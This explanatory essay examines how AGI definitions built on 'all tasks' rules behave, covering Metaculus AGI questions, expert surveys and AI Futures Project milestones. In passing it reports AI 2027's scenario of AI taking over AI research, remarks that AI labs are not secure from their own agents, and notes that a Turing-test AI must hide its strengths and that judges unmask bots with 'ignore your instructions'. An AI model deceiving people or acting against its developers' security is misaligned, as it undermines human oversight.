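The tasks on a real list are not independent, and a missing breakthrough could hold all of them back. Suppose AI cannot master any task until a breakthrough arrives at date *C*, and each task then takes its own additional time *X*ᵢ. Then every *T*ᵢ is *C* + *X*ᵢ, so the first and last crossings both move by *C* and the gap between them does not change. If the breakthrough takes 5 years, the first and last crossings for ten tasks move from 0.3 and 8.8 years to 5.3 and 13.8, still 8.5 years apart. Two people can therefore disagree by a decade about when the breakthrough will arrive and still agree about how long the partial crossing will last.

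The gap exists only because AI masters different tasks at different times, and it shrinks if those times are strongly linked. For example, suppose the ten tasks fall into two groups of five, and AI masters all the tasks in a group together. The list then behaves like a list of two tasks. The first crossing comes at 1.5 years and the last at 4.5, so the gap is 3 years instead of 8.5. If AI masters all ten tasks together, the "any" and "all" rules take effect on the same day.

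A late breakthrough could also complete all the remaining tasks at once, as in the argument that AI will use automated research to fix its own weaknesses. Adding such an event to the ten-task model, expected after 6 years, reduces the expected time to the last crossing from 8.8 years to 4.4 and roughly halves the gap. An "all" rule would still not be a much better safety trigger, because automating AI research is itself a risk-relevant ability, and the rule would take effect only after AI had it.

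Some evidence suggests that abilities are linked. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that a variety of AI capabilities correlate highly with the amount of computing power used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training. But abilities can improve together and still reach human level at different times. If long-term memory always reached human level four years after mathematics, the two dates would be perfectly correlated and still four years apart. A correlation with computing power is therefore not enough to estimate the gap between the dates.

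### Passing every test in one sitting

An AI that has mastered every task can still fail an all-tasks test, because mastery rarely means succeeding every time. If an AI has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 tests and its failures are independent, its chance of passing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To have a 90% chance of passing them all, it would need about a 99.5% chance of passing each one.

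A person who passed each of the 20 tests 95% of the time would also fail the full set almost two times in three, so a strict "all" rule may require an AI to be more consistent than the humans it is compared with. Allowing two failures solves most of the problem, since the same AI or person would pass at least 18 of the 20 tests about 92% of the time.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. An AI with a 36% chance of passing in one sitting has about an 89% chance of passing at least once in five, if the sittings are independent. A definition that does not limit the number of attempts is therefore much easier to satisfy than it looks. Failures with a common cause also make a pass more likely, because they tend to occur in the same sitting, which leaves more sittings with no failures.

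The multiplication is realistic for some kinds of work. Coey uses an "O-ring" model, in which the output of a job is the product of how well each task is done, so one bad step can ruin the whole. An AI agent that has to carry out many steps alone faces this problem, and an "all" rule measures something important in that case. But Coey points out that if people can easily divide up the job, they can give the AI only the steps it does better and keep the rest. AI could then have large economic effects well before its worst performance reached human level.

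### Lists that can always grow

The model assumes a fixed list of tasks, but many definitions of AGI have no list. *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes AGI as AI that can do "any intellectual task that a human can". There is good reason to be this strict. According to the article, businesses that expect AGI within a few quarters usually justify this with a much lower bar, and the resulting hype has led some high-school students to avoid fields they now think are pointless.

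Nobody can list every intellectual task, so no number of successes can show that a system is AGI under this wording. Critics can always propose another task, and they may be right that the AI cannot do it.

Adding new tasks, even slowly, can greatly delay the point at which an "all" rule is met. If only one task remains, and AI takes 3 years on average to master it, the expected wait is 3 years. But if critics add an average of one new task a year, at random times, and each also takes 3 years on average, the expected wait until no tasks are left is about 19 years. With two new tasks a year, it is about 200 years. The wait grows because another task is nearly always outstanding, even though AI masters each one as quickly as before.

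*The Relativity of AGI* makes a more general argument against defining AGI as the ability to solve any problem. An unlimited range of problems includes some that no computer program can solve, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. If somebody limits the range so that a system can succeed, the definition depends entirely on the limit they choose. Defining AGI as the ability to do "any task a human can do" excludes the unsolvable problems, because humans cannot solve them either, but "human" tasks still need a boundary, and people disagree about where it lies.

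The paper also considers definitions that tolerate some failures, requiring a system to reach a threshold on all but a small share of the tasks it is likely to meet. It proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can still make a passing system fail if it brings in tasks on which the system does badly. This matters most for a system that has only just passed. A system that passes comfortably can still pass after small changes under a "k of n" rule, but under an "all" rule one new failure is always enough to fail it.

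The ARC-AGI benchmarks show how quickly AI can get through a fixed list of tasks. When ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 in March, humans scored 100% and the best AI systems scored 0.26%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed the benchmark with the adapter described earlier. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in this setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Cheaper systems were not far behind. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system, based on an open model, that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard while running on a single graphics card without internet access.

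ARC Prize is already exploring what its next benchmark should test, including open-ended innovation. It had warned at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it is not moving the goalposts. Its benchmarks are meant to find the remaining gaps between AI and people, so it makes sense to replace each one as AI catches up. But if a contract took effect when AI had passed "the ARC-AGI tests", without naming a version, it would be unclear when that condition had been met.

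A contract can avoid this by fixing the list in advance. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares definitions partly by whether anyone can change them after seeing how a system performs. Definitions based on doing "any" or "most" cognitive tasks do badly, because people can enlarge or narrow the set of tasks afterward. The ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use do better, because they come from an established theory of human intelligence and nobody can drop one without others noticing. Aguilera Briones also recommends recording who may revise a definition and how they must justify the change, so that outsiders can tell an improvement from a convenient adjustment.

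Developers can train for a fixed list of tests, so AI may pass every test on it while still lacking the general ability that the tests were supposed to indicate. People who write triggers have to choose between a fixed list that AI may complete too early and an open one that it may never complete. For a trigger that brings in precautions, the fixed list is usually safer, because starting precautions too early costs money but never starting them provides no protection.

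Some researchers try to avoid lists by defining intelligence as the ability to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that such definitions come with a natural measure, the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, proposes counting the settings humans have to tune for a system, where fewer settings mean more adaptability. These measures remove the need to test every task, but somebody still has to choose the new tasks. Kriuk's definition, for example, requires competitive performance across "a diverse distribution of tasks", and people can argue about what belongs in that distribution much as they argue about a list.

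### Where the model breaks down

Under any distribution, an "all" rule can never take effect before an "any" rule for the same list, but the size of the gap between them depends on the exponential assumption. Suppose instead that AI masters each task at a uniformly random time within the next 6 years, so that the average is again 3. The expected last crossing is then about 5.5 years instead of 8.8 for ten tasks, and 5.9 instead of 15.6 for 100 tasks. Long lists cause long delays only if some tasks can take a very long time to master. The persistence of some weaknesses described earlier suggests that this is possible, but nobody has enough data to say which distribution is more accurate.

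People also choose the tasks for a reason, whereas in the model they all come from the same pool. Critics tend to choose tasks that AI currently fails, and companies have an incentive to choose tasks that it passes. Aguilera Briones objects to letting the party that claims to have AGI pick the tests. Putting a task on a well-known list can also lead developers to work on it, so its *T*ᵢ may fall sharply while similar unlisted tasks take as long as before.

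A *T*ᵢ may not be a single date, because whether a model passes can depend on the harness. For example, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game that GPT-5.6 Sol solved only with settings that let it keep its reasoning and condense long histories.

Finally, the model assumes that AI never loses an ability. But retraining a system to improve one skill may make another worse, and a developer may withdraw a system altogether. Suppose one version passes tests A and B and its successor passes B and C. Together they have passed all three tests, but neither version passes all three. Because a definition of AGI applies to single systems, an "all" rule can be met no earlier than the latest *T*ᵢ and may be met later. An "any" rule does not have this problem, because one system with one ability is enough.

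## Metaculus's two AGI questions

Two long-running questions on the forecasting site Metaculus follow the same "all" rule. Each lists four conditions and resolves (is officially settled) only when a single AI system meets all four. AI can probably do most of what the easier list requires, but that question is still open, and the best-known obstacle is the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge.

### The weakly general AI question

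Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when somebody would first devise, test and publicly announce a "weakly general" AI system. The question opened on January 18, 2020, and can stay open until 2200. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces its text as it stood in 2023. To qualify, a system must do four things that a typical college-educated person could supposedly do with ease:

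- pass a Turing test reliably, at the standard set for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd sentences, such as the Winogrande set
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working only from images of the pages (in 2016 this took a score of 600)
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play

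In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a machine that is trying to pass for human. The Loebner Prize was a contest of this kind that ran from 1991 to 2019. According to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot had to fool half the judges to win the silver medal and its $25,000 prize, and no chatbot ever won it.

A Winograd sentence contains a pronoun that a reader can interpret only by understanding the situation. In "The ladder would not fit in the shed because it was too long", "it" means the ladder. If "long" becomes "short", "it" means the shed.

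The system also has to be "a single unified software system", which excludes a bundle of specialist programs, one for each condition. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects on the screen while it plays the game.

Metaculus can resolve the question after a direct demonstration, or after a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system could meet the conditions. If people dispute the claim, Anthony and two AI experts Anthony picks decide by majority vote. The official date is then the day the system and its abilities first became public, which may be well before the vote.

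### Which conditions AI has met

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick posted on X that only the Atari game was left. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the SAT. This is a fair summary of what AI can do, but the evidence is much better for the SAT than for the Turing test.

According to Blockchain.News, GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile on the SAT in 2023, well above the 75th that the question requires. The 2023 wording also requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Outsiders can hardly check this, because developers train on huge amounts of web text and rarely disclose its contents.

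GPT-3 was probably the wrong model to credit with the Winograd sentences. It scored just under 90% on the original sentences and about 78% on Winogrande, according to OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model. The 90% bar is close to human performance. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) reports that people in an online experiment scored 92%, and that a 2016 contest also required 90%. Models have improved so much since GPT-3 that any leading one should now pass.

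The best evidence on the Turing test comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). In each of 1,023 games, a judge had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was human. When GPT-4.5 was told to act like an introverted young person who used slang, judges chose it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. Without those instructions, the figure was only 36%. For ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, it was 23%, which suggests that the judges were not merely guessing.

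A Loebner final was harder than Jones and Bergen's test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 LessWrong post, describes a format in which each of four judges questioned a bot and a person for 25 minutes. The median game in Jones and Bergen's study had eight messages. Most of their judges made small talk, but the most accurate ones said something bizarre or told the machine to ignore its instructions. Expert judges would know to do this from the start. The LessWrong post predicted that the Turing test would be the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one with an opponent who can look for weak points.

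Longer games have given mixed results. Temtsin and colleagues describe 15-minute games in a follow-up to Jones and Bergen's study. With a persona, GPT-5 passed as human 59% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 passed 56% of the time. But when Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 games without a time limit, GPT-4-Turbo fooled only one judge. GPT-4-Turbo is an older model, so its failure is weak evidence about current ones. The 15-minute games are better evidence, and they suggest that a longer conversation makes the test harder but not impossible to pass.

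The Loebner rule is also a noisy standard. If a chatbot has probability *p* of fooling each judge, and the judges decide independently, its chance of fooling at least two out of four is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ − 4*p*(1 − *p*)³

If a chatbot imitates a human perfectly, the judges can only guess, so *p* is 0.5 and the chatbot wins the medal only 69% of the time. A chatbot that fools each judge 30% of the time still wins 35% of the time. One contest would therefore be weak evidence, and the question does not define how often a system has to win to pass "reliably".

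An AI's strengths can also count against it here. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot won the Loebner bronze medal in 2018, remarked that a bot that knows the exact population of Norway does not seem very human. Jones and Bergen's judges were more accurate than usual when they picked the witness who didn't know something as the human. An AI with uneven abilities therefore has to hide what it does too well. A commercial model would also need to lose the recognizable way of refusing dangerous requests that its developers deliberately gave it.

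Whether AI has met the Turing condition depends on which Loebner contest is meant. Games lasted from 5 to 25 minutes over the years, according to Temtsin and colleagues. GPT-4.5's results would probably be good enough for the 5-minute version, but they don't show that AI can pass the 25-minute version with expert judges.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground maze, collecting keys and avoiding traps. The game is difficult for systems that learn by trial and error because it rarely rewards the player, so a beginner gets almost no sign of which moves were good. Even so, when Metaculus's question *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge* (2017) closed in August 2018, forecasters expected AI to reach that level in June 2019, less than a year later.

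The 100-hour limit makes the condition harder to meet than playing well alone. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, and researchers commonly allow game-playing systems 200 million. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on this game in 2020, but it needed far more than 100 hours of practice and could not have taken the SAT.

General-purpose models start with an advantage because their training has already covered what keys and ladders are for. In early 2025, the essay *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* described a trial in which Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a computer through its screen, played a simplified platform game built by the essay's author. Operator recognized the hazards and worked out how to use a poorly explained grappling tool without help. But it got stuck on a ladder because it could not detect that it was moving upward, and it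 finished only after several hints. The essay concludes that AI had met the original intent of the Atari condition. That conclusion is too generous, given the easier game and the hints, but the trial does suggest that Operator's main problem was visual perception.

Newer models are far better at this sort of exploration. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are the strongest sign that a general-purpose model could now explore the 24 rooms. ARC Prize reports that Astra kept precise notes on objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans, in a compact notation it made up as it played. But Montezuma's Revenge, unlike those games, requires quick reflexes to time jumps well. A tester could pause the game between frames to give a slow model time to think, and the question's wording seems to allow this, because it limits play to the "equivalent" of 100 hours in real time.

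### Why the question is still open

The explanation may be that AI lacks an ability, that nobody has run the right test, or that the unified-system clause rules out the existing evidence. AI clearly has the abilities needed for the SAT and the Winograd sentences, and it plausibly has those needed for the Atari game and a full Loebner final, though this is unproven.

The lack of a test probably matters most. Nobody holds the Loebner contest anymore, and a developer would gain little commercially from getting its best model through an Atari game. Metaculus would accept a credible statement without a demonstration, so a company that was sure of its model could try to resolve the question with a blog post. *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026) quotes Mollick as joking in March that "the labs could do the funniest thing right now".

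The unified-system clause makes it hard to count the evidence collected so far, because the question requires a single model and Mollick's list credits three. GPT-4.5 could surely have handled the SAT and the Winograd sentences, but Temtsin and colleagues note that OpenAI has since withdrawn it, so outsiders can no longer test it on an Atari game. Someone would have to test a current model on every task.

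Even then, people might disagree about the result. A modern coding agent would probably write a small program to play Montezuma's Revenge, and the clause leaves unclear whether that program is part of the system or one of the separate specialists it excludes. The model would also have read walkthroughs of the game during training, so a skeptic could deny that it had learned the game from "just visual inputs". Anthony and the two experts would have to settle both points.

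Forecasters have argued for years about whether to resolve the question by its exact wording or its spirit. The Operator essay describes the question as resolved "in spirit" since 2020. On Manifold, a rival forecasting site, a trader in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* bet against it, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the unified-system requirement. In the LessWrong discussion *Is weakly general AI already possible*, from the time of GPT-4, a commenter called the conditions other than the Turing test relatively easy, but said it would be amusing if a text-based system failed on the Atari technicality.

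Metaculus is right to follow the letter of its questions, because it scores people on their forecasts and should not change the terms afterward. But a question's literal terms can also leave its outcome unclear. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as "Ambiguous", presumably because the contest no longer existed. The weak question avoids that problem by requiring only a test of the same type.

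### The general AI question

*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), which opened on August 23, 2020, sets a higher standard. Its conditions are things that "at least some humans" can do, so they need not be easy for a typical graduate. The thresholds below come from Manifold's question of the same title, which copies the Metaculus wording, and from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves the text of March 2026.

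| Condition | What the system must do | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass a two-hour adversarial test with text, images and audio | Nobody has shown it |
| Robotics | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or the equivalent, from instructions | Ability probably missing |
| Question answering | Average at least 90% across all tasks in a dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues | None |
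| Programming | Solve at least 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt | Probably only the lack of a test |

The question-answering dataset, MMLU, covers 57 subjects. Google reported an average of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, and later models have done better. For the APPS problems, the system's first program has to pass every check, and later attempts don't count. Models that can finish software tasks of a day or more should be able to solve most of the interview questions, unless faulty problems in the benchmark lower the score.

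In the adversarial Turing test, judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine. A system needs to pass only once, provided that Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. This is more lenient than the weak question, which requires a system to pass reliably, but two hours gives a judge far more chances to find a weakness. In October 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus's *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022) was May 2029.

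Assembling the model car is the condition AI is least likely to meet at present. A system must read the instructions, handle small parts and correct mistakes as it goes, and the evidence described earlier suggests that robots are still poor at this kind of work. The system may use whatever "appropriate actuators" it needs, but under the unified-system clause the same AI must also pass the Turing test and write the programs.

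Metaculus must have changed this list after the question opened in 2020, since the car kit it names dates from around 2021. The version on Manifold also required at least 75% in every subject of the question-answering dataset, a rule missing from the March 2026 text. That rule put one "all" requirement inside another, and a few dozen wrong entries in one subject's answer key could have kept the question open however good the AI was. Dropping it was sensible, but forecasts made before and after the change are not quite about the same event.

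### How the forecasts have moved

Metaculus publishes the median of its community's forecast, which is the date forecasters consider equally likely to be too early or too late. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, from spring 2023, reports the earliest medians in the table.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
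| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open | The Decoder |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 | Barnett |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
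| March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| Between mid-May and late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

The newest forecasts are September 3, 2027, for weakly general AI and November 8, 2030, for general AI. Metaculus does not date them, but they are from after May 15, 2026, because the same page lists a question about gas storage on that day as already resolved. The middle half of the forecast runs from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

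Both medians fell by more than 15 years in about a year, between 2022 and 2023. By October 2025, the weak AGI median had moved 21 months later, from January 2026 to October 2027, although AI had improved greatly in the meantime. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), Mollick posted in March 2026 that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. That can be true only of the last few months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because the median was still 2042 in spring 2022.

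### What the median means when one odd condition is left

If AI has already met three of the four conditions, the date for the whole question depends only on the fourth. On Mollick's account, a forecast for "weakly general AI" is therefore a forecast of when somebody will show, or credibly state, that a suitable system can explore 24 rooms of an Atari game.

A median doesn't show why forecasters expect a delay. Suppose the median wait is 14 months. One forecaster may believe that AI will need about that long to become good enough at the game. Another may believe that AI is already good enough, but that the chance of anyone demonstrating it is only 5% each month. The chance of no demonstration in 14 months is then 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, so this forecaster's median is also about 14 months. Forecasters who are only waiting for a demonstration must move their median date a month later for each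 month that passes without one. This may partly explain why the forecast moved later while AI improved.

A related question suggests that forecasters were considering more than the Atari game. Metaculus's *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) allows less than 30 minutes of learning, instead of the weak question's 100 hours. In November 2025 its median was April 29, 2026, about a year and a half before the median for weakly general AI. If a specialist program would count for the 30-minute version, the gap could come from the unified-system clause or from doubts about the Turing test. It could also come from differences between the two groups of forecasters, since only 62 people had forecast on the Atari question, compared with about 1,700 on the weak question.

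Some of those 1,700 forecasters may not be forecasting the four conditions. People who see a headline about "general AI" can easily enter the date on which they expect AI to be generally capable. If so, the median mixes forecasts of two different events, and nobody can separate them using the published figure. For the same reason, the three years between the newest medians are poor evidence of how long AI will take to go from weak to strong generality. If forecasters took the conditions literally, the gap would mostly be the time between AI meeting the Atari game condition and meeting the model car condition.

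### Questions that wait for AGI

Other Metaculus questions measure time from the arrival of AGI, so a late resolution delays them too. In one, forecasters predict how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The median fell from 32.8 months in late October 2025 to 28.1 in the newest forecast. Suppose AI could do everything else on the weak list in 2025, but nobody gets a model through Montezuma's Revenge until 2028, and superintelligence follows in 2029. The official answer would be one year, although four years would have passed since AI had the other abilities. A forecaster who was right about the pace of AI could therefore do badly on this question.

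Metaculus also has a series of questions about the world five years after AGI. Forecasters put the chance that humans will be extinct by then at 1%, and they expect 39.7% of the US population to be employed. If an odd condition delays the official arrival of AGI by three years, these questions will be about the world three years later. Readers will then learn little from them about the early effects of advanced AI, and forecasters will wait longer to find out whether they were right.

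In Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, a few traders are betting on whether the system that resolves Metaculus's general question will fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI. They put the chance at 76%, but the market cannot resolve until Metaculus's question does.

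## Expert surveys and forecasters' staged milestones

Surveys can show how much a question's wording affects forecast dates, because researchers can put different versions to different people, whereas Metaculus's forecasters all answer the same one. In the largest survey of AI researchers, two descriptions of nearly the same event produced dates about 70 years apart. Other forecasters have moved from asking for a single date for AI that can do everything to asking about a series of narrower milestones on the way there.

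### "Every task" and "every occupation"

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023, all of whom had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Of these, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 answered a separate question about when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

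Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers, then averaged the curves. The table gives the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, along with results from two earlier surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
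|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the date for tasks should be no earlier than the date for occupations, but respondents in 2023 put it 69 years earlier.

Grace and colleagues do not know why answers to the two questions differ, but they list several possible reasons. Respondents who got the occupations question had first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last. Only respondents who got the tasks question had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks.

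The warm-up questions are probably a large part of the explanation. People who have just named a very hard occupation will have it in mind when they estimate a date for all occupations, while people asked about "every task" without a warm-up may picture a very capable machine and forget the tasks it still couldn't do. The survey can't confirm this because the two sets of questions differed in several ways. Giving the warm-up to half of the people who answer the tasks question would be a better test.

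Forecasts also varied with how the question was asked, even when the definition stayed the same. Some respondents estimated the chance that machines would beat humans at every task within 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years. Others estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 17 years.

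The respondents also seem to have misjudged which abilities would come last. They expected AI to be able to wire a new home after 17 years, prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal after 22, and solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems after 27. They also named computer and mathematical jobs more often than any other category as among the last to be automated. About three years after the survey, OpenAI disclosed its proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, while robots remain poor at work like wiring a house. Forecasting when an "all" rule will be met requires guessing which ability will come last, and even experts may guess badly.

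### Definitions that allow some failures

Other surveys have used something like the "k of n" rules described earlier, which let AI fail a few tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that asked about machines that could "collectively" do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This wording allowed a different program to do each task, which Metaculus's unified-system clause rules out.

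The most recent survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), also has a 90% rule, but a stricter one. It reports the views of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labor. A system can therefore fall short on a tenth of a lawyer's tasks and still qualify, but if it falls short on more than that, strong results in other occupations can't make up for it.

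The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100. Someone who held all the experts' median views would reach even odds later, in the late 2050s.

In a forecast that was much easier to check, the same panel's median for the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months left in the year, the panel's forecast was almost certainly too low.

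*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found a similar pattern when it compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts did better but were still too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The panel's date of 2050 may also be too late, although a mistake about software tasks is only weak evidence about other occupations. The panel's forecast for 2026 looked doubtful within weeks, but it could take decades to check the one for 2050.

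### The AI Futures Project's ladder

The AI Futures Project is a research group whose 2025 scenario, AI 2027, describes AI taking over AI research and then becoming superintelligent. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* breaks this process into stages and estimates the time between them. It begins with an AI that can do the job of the best human coder and ends with one that is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. The group has since revised its definitions, and its current milestones include these three:

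| Milestone | Test | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median, April 2026) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI | Likely in 2027 (all authors, November 2026) |
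| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | In virtually all cognitive tasks, AI matches or beats the best human specialists | 35–65% chance before 2028 (November 2026) |

The forecast for automated coding comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and is out of date, since AI that replaces researchers in 2027 would almost certainly replace programmers by then too. The November forecasts come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the authors, had given AI that replaces researchers only even odds of arriving before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

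The first two tests handle unevenness sensibly. They compare the total value of AI with that of people, so a weakness counts only to the extent that it slows the work. An AI that programs 20 times as fast as a person but needs three attempts at every user interface could still pass, though it might fail if it could not do some essential step at all. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which covers "virtually all" cognitive tasks, is much closer to an all-tasks definition, so the first two milestones serve as warnings before AI has to be good at everything.

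Surveys can also measure how far AI is from the first two milestones. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use its best models instead of the older GPT-5.2. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. This suggests that AI is partway to these milestones, because it is worth many colleagues but people are still worth having. A company will likely never face the exact choice in the milestones' definitions, so evidence about them will probably have to come from hypothetical questions like this one.

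Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain how they forecast automated coding in August. Their favorite method starts with "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If *u* is the uplift today, *U* is the uplift at which AI could replace the programmers, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, then the wait in months is

*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

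Kokotajlo estimated *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5, which gives a wait of 21 months and a date in spring 2028. But the result depends heavily on *u*, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees had put their own uplift at 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from an experiment by METR, would push the date back to 2030. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR thinks its figure is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

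### How the scenario has scored

A detailed scenario has the advantage that its authors can grade it. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, so a year of predicted progress was taking about 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75% in July. In August, the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90% and calculated that automated coding would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace.

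Some predictions failed outright. The scenario had China merging its AI companies' projects into one by mid-2026, but by August this had apparently not happened. The biggest numerical error was on public concern, since AI had not become a more prominent issue at all on the survey measure the scenario's authors had chosen. They also doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI are as secure as the scenario's fictional company, because neither is safe from its own AI agents.

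The overall pace also depends on how one averages the results. In the February grading, averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer the category averages, but the choice makes a large difference to the forecast.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that by November, AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Their own model had greatly underestimated this, with even its most aggressive version giving less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by then. They redid the forecast for the AI researcher using several methods, which gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is limited evidence that they are right, because several of the methods rely on Anthropic's data or on employees' reports about themselves.

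Naam draws the opposite conclusion from other data. At 80% reliability, the task lengths projected in AI 2027 were 111 times what OpenAI measured on its internal work and 114 times what Google measured. As with the earlier benchmark comparisons, impossible or badly specified tasks may inflate these ratios. Even so, AI progress can be ahead of the scenario in speeding up research but behind it in handling messy work on its own, which a single percentage for its pace doesn't show.

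### From AI research to everything else

The biggest disagreement about the milestones is over the step from automating AI research to matching top experts in every field. Tadepalli argues that faster AI research is evidence only for automating AI research. People who expect a long gap between the two milestones usually think that something outside AI research will hold progress back, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, and METR's findings about Anthropic are not evidence about such obstacles.

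Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, but expects the remaining milestones to follow quickly because such a system could build better AIs. Tadepalli is right that this speed is an additional assumption, which METR's report does not support. If the assumption is wrong, AI could meet only part of an all-tasks AGI definition for years, running its own research while people still do much other office work better.

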